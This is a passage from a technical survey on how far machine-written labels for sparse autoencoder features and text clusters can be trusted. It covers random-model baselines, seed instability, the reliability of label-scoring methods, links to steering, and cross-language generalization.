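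Random models can produce features with good labels because they pass on structure from their input. The same token starts with the same vector each time, and fixed random weights treat it in a similar way wherever it appears. Suppose that a vector x combines a few active properties of the text, z, through a table of numbers D, so that x = Dz. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few properties remain in a new arrangement, and a sparse autoencoder may be able to recover them. Real models also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks can still preserve this structure and may even strengthen it. The noise control removes the consistent link between a token and its vector, and its labels were close to useless.

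A label can therefore be true of a feature that the model never learned. In the version before training, one feature was most active on the word "papers", and its label began by describing that word. The description is accurate, but it is only about the text and gives no information about training. Another feature's strongest examples all contained the word "trainers", which variously meant tennis coaches, training devices and running shoes. Its label began "Nouns denoting people who train others". The explainer had turned a repeated word into a concept that didn't fit the devices or the shoes.

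Other tests do separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on the first token, p₂ the share on the second, and so on. The entropy H is zero for a feature that responds to only one token. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, where features are more likely to represent something many words can express, but it stayed low in randomized models.

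A feature is more likely to be meaningful if it responds to many different tokens and its label still predicts its activity. High entropy alone isn't enough, since features from the noise control had it too. Heap and colleagues found features with both properties in the trained model, but in the randomized versions, label scores tended to fall as features responded to more tokens. The label "apostrophes" would therefore need much stronger evidence of learning than a label for an idea that people express in many different words.

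### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder. The encoder is the half that determines which text activates each feature, and the decoder is the half that stores the features' directions. The researchers tested several designs on Google's Gemma-2-2B, and scored labels for 200 features from each version. For one common design, the results were:

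| Version | Random part | What training could change | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | None after training | Everything | Average of 0.90 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions, held near random starting values | The encoder, and the directions within a limit | Average of 0.88 |
| Frozen encoder | Weights that determine which text activates a feature | Activation thresholds and the decoder | Above 0.7 for about 30% of features |

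The score is the share of texts for which another model, given the label, correctly predicted whether the feature was active. Half of the texts activated the feature, so guessing would score about 0.5. The abstract gives the soft-frozen score as 0.87.

The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because its directions still had plenty of room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In this 2,304-dimensional space, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given concept. Training can raise that to about 0.6 within the 0.8 limit, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder, which determines the activating examples that the labels describe, could learn freely.

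The frozen encoder is a better null comparison for those labels, and it did much worse. Even so, almost a third of its features scored above 0.7. The language model had itself been trained, so its activity already reflected similarities between texts, and some random directions through that activity will pick out texts that resemble each other. A good label for such a feature may describe something the model represents without showing that the autoencoder found a natural unit of the model.

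Korznikov and colleagues' wider conclusion, that random baselines match trained autoencoders, also needs some qualification. They report that the baselines scored 0.69 on finding known concepts and 0.73 on editing facts, while the trained autoencoder scored 0.72 on both. But the two baseline scores come from different versions. The 0.69 comes from one with completely frozen decoder directions, which scored only 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 comes from a soft-frozen one. Across the models and layers they tested, trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on finding concepts and 20 of 30 on editing. The results still show that average label scores differ little between a trained autoencoder and a heavily restricted one.

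### Features that disappear on a rerun

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If the autoencoder's features were the model's natural units, a different seed should produce roughly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each feature to a counterpart in the other run and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

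Only 42% of features were shared for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. Longer training increased the overlap, larger autoencoders reduced it, and an older ReLU design was more stable.

With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's features still appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. So some features reappear reliably, while others seem to appear in only one run.

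Features that appeared in more runs had better label scores on average, but a good score didn't guarantee that a feature would reappear. One feature's label, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865. The feature's closest match in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. The researchers chose this example for its sharp contrast, so it isn't typical. But a reader who saw only the first run would have had a specific, well-supported label and no sign that the feature might be missing from another run.

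In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears across training runs. They compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4.1% and 32.0%. GPT-5 told the two types apart from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. Removing unstable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions less, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to allow for their lower activity.

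But together, the unstable features occupied a similar region of the model's activity in every run, so they weren't just noise. Each run divided that region differently. Suppose one autoencoder divides expressions of time into past and future, and another divides them into near and distant. Neither set of labels would reappear in the other run, but both runs would support the broader claim that the model represents time. If a feature disappears in another run, researchers can therefore check whether other features jointly cover the same texts before concluding that the pattern was an accident.

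### Clusters that change on a rerun

Clusters of text can also change from run to run. Miller and Alexander ran each of their three real methods with 50 seeds and compared the results using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two runs group the bios identically and about 0 when they agree only by chance. The average was 0.25 for LDA, 0.79 for MiniLM and 0.91 for doc2vec. The doc2vec clusters, which were the most stable, were the ones people had rated below random groups. Clusters that a method finds consistently may still be of no interest to the person reading their names.

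Of the datasets that Soroka and colleagues clustered, only the insurance and programming conversations produced unstable clusters. Labels can be accurate even when the clusters change between runs. For example, one run might sort insurance conversations by underwriting task and the next by type of business, and every conversation would fit its label in both.

In their method, names can also affect the groups. The algorithm uses the similarity of cluster descriptions to decide which pairs the language model should consider merging first. Each description depends on a random sample of summaries, so a different sample could change which clusters merge and what the final clusters are.

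To check whether a cluster has reappeared, an analyst should therefore compare its members, not its name. Random groups of Twitter bios would probably get names like "Mixed Political Views" in every run, even though their members changed completely. A cluster could also keep nearly all its members and get a new name.

Suppose a rerun splits the invented complaint cluster, sending 17 of its 30 conversations to a cluster about refunds and 13 to one about personal conflicts. The label "Drafting complaint messages" still describes 28 of the original 30. But the old cluster's size, 1.5% of the archive, depended partly on one run, so an analyst shouldn't report it as the frequency of complaint drafting. To measure that frequency, the analyst could define complaint drafting and apply the definition to all 2,000 conversations. This would find the 28 plus the 12 from elsewhere, or 2% of the archive,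 regardless of how the next run grouped them.

A feature's label can also stay useful if everyone works with the same saved autoencoder, since the feature will respond to the same text. The label then describes a unit of that autoencoder. To claim that the language model itself has a distinct unit for "country names in Supreme Court citations", researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on one seed.

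## Do the scores given to automatic labels measure their quality?

A machine-written feature label usually comes with a score for how well it predicts where the feature is active. Researchers use these scores to discard bad labels, choose features to study and compare autoencoder designs. A high average score doesn't show that a model learned anything, since features of randomized models can also get high average scores. A score could still help separate good labels from bad ones if it stays about the same when someone repeats the test and rises when the label improves.

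### From simulation to Delphi

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic procedure at OpenAI. GPT-4 read texts with a neuron's activity shown for each token and wrote a short explanation. A scorer then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. This method is called simulation because the scorer imitates the neuron.

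OpenAI released labels and scores for every neuron in GPT-2. According to its announcement, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted, the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and even GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues also argue that it measures the wrong thing. A sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a label should mainly separate the texts that activate the feature from those that don't. Their open-source software, Delphi, therefore offers simpler tests, including detection and fuzzing. The purity score comes from a separate toolkit called FADE.

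| Method | The scorer's task | How the score works | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activity on each token | Correlation between predicted and real activity | 0 |
| Detection | Decide which whole texts activate the feature | Average of the share of active texts and the share of inactive texts judged correctly | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature | The same average, for correctly and incorrectly marked texts | 0.5 |
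| Purity | Rate how clearly each text expresses the label | Higher if the texts that express the label are also the ones with the strongest activity | The share of texts that express the label |

Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with the model Llama 70B would cost about $590 by detection, about $680 by fuzzing, and $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation.

### Scoring one label by hand

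EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Here are six invented sentences to test a label for it:

| | Sentence | Activity on "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Please don't stop the music | 9 |
| 2 | The rain won't stop today | 7 |
| 3 | They don't stop for lunch | 8 |
| 4 | The bus stop was empty | 0 |
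| 5 | She bought two green apples | – |
| 6 | Our train leaves at noon | – |

The feature is inactive on every other word. Suppose its label is "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, and the scorer applies it perfectly.

- In detection, the scorer picks sentences 1 to 4. It is right about all three active sentences and two of the three inactive ones, so the score is (3/3 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83.
- In simulation, the scorer predicts an activity of 10 on "stop" in four sentences and 0 on the other 26 words. The correlation with the real activity across all 30 words is 0.84.
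- In fuzzing, the scorer sees each active sentence twice, once with "stop" marked and once with another word marked, such as "rain". It judges all six correctly and scores 1.
- In purity, the scorer rates sentences 1 to 4 as expressing the label. We then rank the sentences by activity and, at each one that expresses the label, calculate the share of sentences so far that do. This share is 1 for the three active sentences. Sentence 4 ties with the other two inactive ones, so its share is 4/6. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/6) / 4 = 0.92.

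A label that is too narrow can get nearly the same scores. The label "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is wrong only about sentence 2, so it scores 0.83 on detection and 0.85 on simulation. Neither score shows which mistake the label makes.

The scores also depend heavily on the choice of test sentences. If we replace the bus stop sentence with an unrelated one, the broad label gets a perfect detection score. This is closer to the usual test, because researchers tend to choose inactive texts at random and few random texts mention a bus stop. The simulation score rises from 0.84 to 0.99 if we calculate it from only the three active sentences. EleutherAI acknowledges both problems and describes random counterexamples as a weak test of whether a label is too broad.

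A high detection score can also overstate how well a label finds active texts. Paulo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of texts activate a given feature, but about half the texts in a typical detection test do. Suppose a label correctly classifies 95% of active texts and 95% of inactive ones. In a million texts with 100 active ones, it would flag 95 of the active texts and about 50,000 inactive ones.

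### Does the score stay the same when the test changes?

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much these scores depend on choices that have little to do with the label's quality. They used autoencoders for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. They varied one choice at a time:

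- the collection of text, or corpus, which was one of two general web collections, Wikipedia or computer code
- the random draw of activating examples, with five draws of ten texts from each feature's top 100
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording of the label, with three paraphrases of each original

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. To measure reliability, the researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

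ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features measures how much their underlying scores differ, and the variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes when the researchers repeat the test under another condition. An ICC near 1 means the features keep their distinct scores across conditions, while an ICC near 0 means a feature's score in one test barely helps predict its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 when features differ less than expected by chance.

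| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Random draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
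| Label wording | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Label wording | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable method overall. That is fair for changes of explainer or wording, but detection's ICC was also low when the random draw changed. Apart from fuzzing, the methods were much more reliable when the examples stayed the same. So the instability seems to come mainly from the choice of texts, not the wording of the label.

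For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores for those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Comparing the labels from different draws would not have revealed any problem.

Scores can legitimately change with the corpus, because a feature for legal terms might be active in web text but inactive in computer code. But the scores were also unstable between the two general web collections, where this explanation is less convincing.

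### What the low reliability figures mean

ICC can be low even when scores change little. The same algebra feature scored 0.65 on detection in all five draws. With ten active and ten inactive texts, that is 13 correct answers out of 20, and one more correct answer would raise the score by 0.05. The standard deviation between features in these draws was also only about 0.05, so most features had nearly the same detection score, and a change of one answer could reorder them.

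Fuzzing has a similar problem. Its average score was between about 0.51 and 0.57 in every experiment, barely better than guessing. If the scorer could hardly do the task, rewording the label would change its results. EleutherAI had earlier found that its scorer failed badly at recognizing incorrectly marked texts. These results are good evidence against relying on this version of fuzzing, but a better scorer or different examples might make the method more reliable.

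The simulation scores from different draws have another odd pattern. These are the averages over all features:

| Model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The averages, each taken over 159 or more features, differed by more than half a point, and in almost the same way for two unrelated models. If the researchers had sampled independently for each feature, the differences should have been only a few hundredths. Something about each draw probably affected all the features together. A shared random seed, for example, could have selected the same positions from every feature's list of examples. The published prompt may also have contributed, because it has the scorer give one number per text, while simulation normally requires one per token.

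This shared movement lowers the ICC, so the near-zero figures probably exaggerate how unstable simulation scores would be in a better-designed test. But it can't explain all of the instability. Adding the same amount to every feature's score wouldn't change which features ranked highest, yet the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another no more than expected by chance. By comparison, two top-ten lists for detection shared about nine features when only the label's wording changed.

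This matters for researchers who study only the features with the best scores, because another draw might have given them an almost entirely different set. It also matters for comparisons between autoencoders. Van der Ben and colleagues estimate that the autoencoder's design accounted for 0% to 15% of the variation they measured, depending on the model and scoring method, and that the four choices they varied accounted for the rest. They recommend repeating the test with several draws and publishing the ICC alongside the average score.

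They studied reliability, not validity, so a false label could still get a stable, high score.

### Labels that failed despite high scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) compared scores with their own judgments of label quality. They examined Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-2B. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activity, be brief, allow for edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one of these criteria:

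| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covered the wrong range of cases | 7 | A list of tokens omitted a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Described the input when the feature was mainly about output | 7 | The label missed that a feature anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature active on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | A list of days and times took 89 words, when 14 would have been enough |

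The 38% depends on a demanding standard, which the two researchers applied themselves. They judged only two labels factually wrong. The first 50 features also aren't a random sample, although there is no obvious reason they would be unusual.

The researchers then built an AI agent that could write test sentences, steer the model and revise its labels. They also had human experts write labels with similar tools, following the five criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the results for 27 features:

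| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| The agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

Embedding scoring turns the label and the texts into vectors and tests whether active texts are more similar to the label than inactive ones are. The three sets of labels scored almost equally on it, but the experts' labels did far worse on detection and fuzzing.

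Perhaps the scorer couldn't apply the experts' careful labels properly. Or perhaps those labels really were worse at predicting activity.

The first explanation looks likely for at least one feature. Delphi's label for it, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label scored 59%. It covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase was active.

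Anyone who applies the expert's label correctly will accept every text that contains "so far", as they would with Delphi's label, and will also accept texts that contain "thus far" or "to date". Accepting those extra texts could lower the score only if the test included many inactive texts with either phrase, which is unlikely if the inactive texts were random. The expert's label should therefore have scored about as well as Delphi's.

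Suppose half the test texts were active. If the scorer correctly rejected all the inactive ones, a score of 59% means it accepted only 18% of the active ones. It would have rejected most texts with "so far", even though the label names that phrase. If it instead accepted all the active texts, it wrongly accepted 82% of the inactive ones, perhaps because they contained the word "to". Either case would produce the published score, and in both the scorer made the mistakes.

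Other features are less clear. An expert described one as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and the label scored 30.5%. An uninformative label would score about 50%, so the scorer did worse than if it had guessed. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the label accurate when they tested it by hand, but the scorer may have done badly because the label was confusing or because it was wrong about the texts in the test.

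The expert labeled a third feature "anticipates the next token being related to applications". This label scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. To use the expert's label in a detection test, the scorer has to guess what Gemma would predict next, which could be hard even if the label describes the feature's effect correctly. The expert's label predicted the feature's activity less well, but that doesn't make it worse for someone who wants to know what the feature does.

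The similar embedding scores suggest that the experts' labels contained the relevant information, but this evidence isn't strong because embedding scores agreed only weakly with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. A better test would be to have people, or a more capable model, apply both sets of labels to the same texts. If the experts' labels still scored poorly, they were probably worse predictors.

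Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that scores can only go so high, because many features have no clean one-sentence description. This could explain why their agent did no better than Delphi, but not why the experts scored low, since Delphi's labels scored much higher on the same features.

When a system selects labels by score, part of the improvement may come from wording that suits the scorer rather than from a better understanding of the feature. On one feature, the agent tried 45 rewordings of its label and gained about two percentage points, without investigating the feature any further. It rarely used its steering tool, which could have revealed effects on output but didn't improve the score. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result did better than both the agent and Delphi.

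### Do people agree with the model that scores the labels?

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much better agreement between people and a model. Three annotators each studied activating examples of 30 features, described what the examples had in common, and predicted whether each feature would be active on 15 new texts. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time.

But the average correlation between the scores that people and the model got for each feature was only 0.74. The correlation can be this low because most features had high scores, with averages ranging from 0.88 to 0.92 across the study's five autoencoder designs. If most features have nearly the same score, a few different answers can change their order.

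Six invented features show how this works:

| Correct predictions out of 15 | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| Person | 14 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 14 |

If the person and the model gave different answers on one text for D and one for F, they agreed on 88 of 90 predictions, or 97.8%. But the correlation between the two rows is only 0.5. If we add a seventh feature with a bad label, on which both got the same 8 predictions right, the correlation rises to 0.97. The score easily separates the bad label from the others, but it can't reliably rank the good ones.

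The high match rate is therefore evidence that a model can stand in for a person on this task, but the task was fairly easy. In the example Jin and colleagues publish, the label is about round shapes, and most of the 15 texts have nothing to do with them. The annotators also worked from their own descriptions and had seen the activating examples, so the study doesn't show how well people would do with only the machine's label. The instructions limited descriptions to 30 words, so the study also doesn't show whether a model would apply a longer, more qualified label as a person would.

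Paulo and colleagues compared the scoring methods with human ratings more directly. People rated how well each of 81 labels fitted several texts, on a scale from unrelated to fully descriptive. The rank correlation with these ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding. Scores from the first three methods clearly matched people's judgments to some extent. But these ratings didn't directly test whether a label was too broad, so "the word 'stop'" might have received high ratings for sentences 1 to 3 even if it was.

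The strong result for fuzzing also contrasts with its near-chance scores in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different scorers, models and examples, so a method's success in one study is weak evidence that another version of it will work.

Human labels haven't always scored worse than automatic ones. EleutherAI found in 2024 that explanations by people and models were similar in quality, and Paulo and colleagues later reported similar scores for labels by Llama, Claude and a human. But in EleutherAI's comparison, one person labeled only 35 features, while the models labeled 350. EleutherAI also cautioned that people don't always write labels to get high detection and fuzzing scores. This applies especially to Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts, whose instructions rewarded precision and attention to edge cases.

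### Do higher scores predict successful steering?

When people want to change a model's behavior, they often choose a feature by its label. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to talk about cake might raise the activity of a feature labeled "cake". A good detection score for that label doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will then talk about cake.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found little evidence that even high-scoring neuron labels described the neurons' causal roles. But they tested neurons in an old model, and labels for sparse autoencoder features might have done better.

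Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring to test labels for a feature's effects. They have the model continue a text once normally and once with the feature's activity raised. A scorer reads each continuation, and the researchers measure how much more probability it assigns to the label after the altered continuation than after the normal one. If raising a feature's activity makes the model write about reputation, the label "words about reputation" should become more probable.

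They compared these scores with the fuzzing scores of labels that described the same features' inputs. The correlation was slightly negative, so features with poor input labels were, if anything, a little easier to describe by their effects. A low fuzzing score can therefore mean that the explainer looked for a pattern in the inputs when the feature is easier to describe by its effect on the output.

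Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, studied the same question for whole autoencoders. They trained 90 of them on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each autoencoder's interpretability score was based on how accurately a language model could use its feature labels to predict activity. For steering, the researchers raised features from each autoencoder while the language model followed ordinary instructions. Another model rated the output from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The ratings were combined with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest one:

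steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Output that fully expressed the concept and followed the instruction but was rated 1 for fluency would score 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5.

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering was about 0.30. Kendall's tau is the share of autoencoder pairs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.30 means that the autoencoder with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

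The relationship was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders, with a correlation of 0.54 when about 50 features were active per token. At about 520 active features, the correlation was −0.22. Each of these groups contained only 15 autoencoders, so both estimates are rough. The study also compared averages for whole autoencoders, so it can't show how much a higher score for one feature's label improves the chance that that feature will steer well.

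Many features have little effect on a model's output even when their labels are accurate, so Wang and colleagues also tried selecting features by their effect. They raised each feature's activity and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Features that caused large changes were much better for steering than those chosen by an earlier method. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero. Someone choosing a feature for steering is therefore likely to learn more from briefly testing its effects than from its label's score.

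## How far does a label hold beyond the examples behind it?

A label generalizes from a few examples. An explainer may work from as few as five texts, usually the ones on which the feature was most active, and readers then apply the label to any text. But the feature may respond to other things when it is less active, or stay inactive on new text that fits the label. Dozens of other features may have the same label. A more specific label fixes some of these problems but worsens others.

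### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into this problem before researchers began using sparse autoencoders on language models. They looked for meaning in BERT's neurons by reading the ten sentences on which each neuron was most active. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the apparent meaning depended on the source of the sentences:

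| Source | What the strongest examples had in common | A label they might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means | "Song meanings" |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They report an event and begin with its date | "Dated historical events" |
| Novels | A character takes an object out of a pocket or briefcase | "Taking something out" |

Across four collections of text, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Someone who used only one collection would have had a specific label and consistent examples to support it.

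Two of the annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was random. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining the patterns. However, both also found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets that came from random directions in BERT's activations. A consistent pattern was therefore no evidence that a neuron was a natural unit of the model.

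Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar vectors, so the sentences furthest in any direction are often neighbors with something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in one may be unrelated to the furthest in another.

Some patterns did hold more widely. For 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested in a single collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activity rose. This held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

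The claim needs to be limited to the collection the examples came from, as in "song meanings, among Quora questions". A narrower label wouldn't have solved the problem, because "song meanings" is already narrow. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several collections. Their advice still applies to sparse autoencoders, since label scores in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments also changed with the choice of text.

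### Why the strongest examples mislead

Even when a sparse autoencoder feature is fairly coherent, its strongest examples are a biased sample of the text that activates it.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a feature's strongest examples commonly cover a narrower range of subjects than its weaker ones. In a model that sorts news stories, one feature was most active on text about nuclear weapons, such as a mention of atomic bombs. It was less active on text about international conflict more broadly, including a passage about sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. Another feature was most active on text about the Space Shuttle, while its weaker examples included other spacecraft and some unrelated subjects.

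Suppose that a feature like the first is active on 1,000 texts in a collection. Of these, 50 are about nuclear weapons, 600 are about other conflicts, and 350 have no clear subject. The collection also contains 150 texts about nuclear weapons on which the feature is inactive. The label "nuclear weapons" then does very differently on three questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many of the ten strongest examples fit the label? | 10 of 10 |
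| How many of all the active texts fit it? | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| How many of all the texts that fit it activate the feature? | 50 of 200 (25%) |

An explainer that sees only the ten strongest examples has no evidence about the other two questions. This setup is common. For example, Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, gives its explainer the five texts that activate a feature most strongly (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*).

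The label "nuclear weapons" is too narrow here. "International conflict" would fit 650 of the 1,000 active texts. Someone who cares only about strong activity could instead keep the original label and add a threshold, as in "nuclear weapons, when activity is high".

Showing the explainer some weaker examples would help it choose between these labels. But the explainer still wouldn't see the 150 texts about nuclear weapons that don't activate the feature, because every example comes from text that does.

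### New text that should activate the feature

The 25% in the last row of the table is the feature's sensitivity, meaning how often it is active on text that fits the label. To measure sensitivity, researchers have to find such text without first checking whether the feature is active on it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro read each label, then write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A label passed if the feature's average activity was higher on the first five. The test is lenient because one strongly activating sentence could be enough to pass. Even so, only 56% of labels written from the strongest examples passed for one set of features from Llama 3.1, and 40% and 44% passed for two sets from GPT-2.

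These failures could come from an inaccurate label or from a feature that responds inconsistently. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, removed the label from the test to separate the two. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature and had it write ten more of the same kind, such as new texts about watermelons if the examples were about watermelons. They measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. When they also gave the model a machine-written label in early trials, its texts were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

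The researchers applied this test to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but there were exceptions even among the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test:

- 82 features (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.
- 23 of those (2% of the total) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.
- 8 features had a label score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero.

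Tian and colleagues warn that the generated texts may explain the zero sensitivity of three of the eight features that scored zero. These texts began with the words that were supposed to activate the feature, but a feature may need some context before them. In general, texts with little before those words failed to activate the feature more often, although most still activated it.

A label can score well on a detection test even if the feature has low sensitivity, meaning that it often stays inactive on texts that fit the label. When the test's inactive texts are chosen at random, hardly any of them fit the label, so these failures barely affect the score.

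Poor imitation doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. People who didn't know where each text came from compared texts with a feature's real examples. They rated 79% of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it.

The published counts may understate how common low sensitivity is, because the researchers excluded many features before the test. They removed features with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens of text. They also removed features that stopped activating on more than a tenth of their own examples when those examples were shortened to snippets. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features.

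The second exclusion was reasonable, because a short snippet may lack context that the feature depends on. But it raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98 across a separate collection of 112 autoencoders. Some of the excluded features may also respond inconsistently to complete texts, and the experiment can't show how many.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. One possible reason is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. For example, a "math" feature may be inactive on algebra because an "algebra" feature is active there instead.

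If a feature labeled "math" misses texts about algebra, "math, except algebra" would be a more accurate label. But if people can't distinguish the missed texts from the real examples, they can't write a narrower label that separates them. Publishing the feature's sensitivity beside its label would be more useful, because readers would know how often to expect a miss.

### The same sentence in another language or script

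A label like "mice" doesn't mention a language, so readers may expect the feature to respond to mice in any language the model handles. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this expectation with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so a sentence can change script without changing its wording or meaning.

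Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel writing, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude wrote reworded versions, which native speakers checked and corrected where necessary. Karne then recorded which sparse autoencoder features of Gemma-3-27B were active at the end of each sentence.

Many features seemed to respond to meaning. English sentences and their reworded Russian translations had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.39 between their active features, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. At one middle layer, each sentence activated about 22 features on average. For two sentences with 22 active features each, a similarity of 0.39 means they share about 12, and 0.13 means they share about 5.

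To test the labels, Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and the reworded Russian version, and whose labels described content rather than spelling or grammar. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
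| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average rate for the two Serbian scripts was 30.1%, about four times the rate for reworded English. But this comparison probably exaggerates Serbian's disadvantage, because Karne had already selected features that worked in English and Russian.

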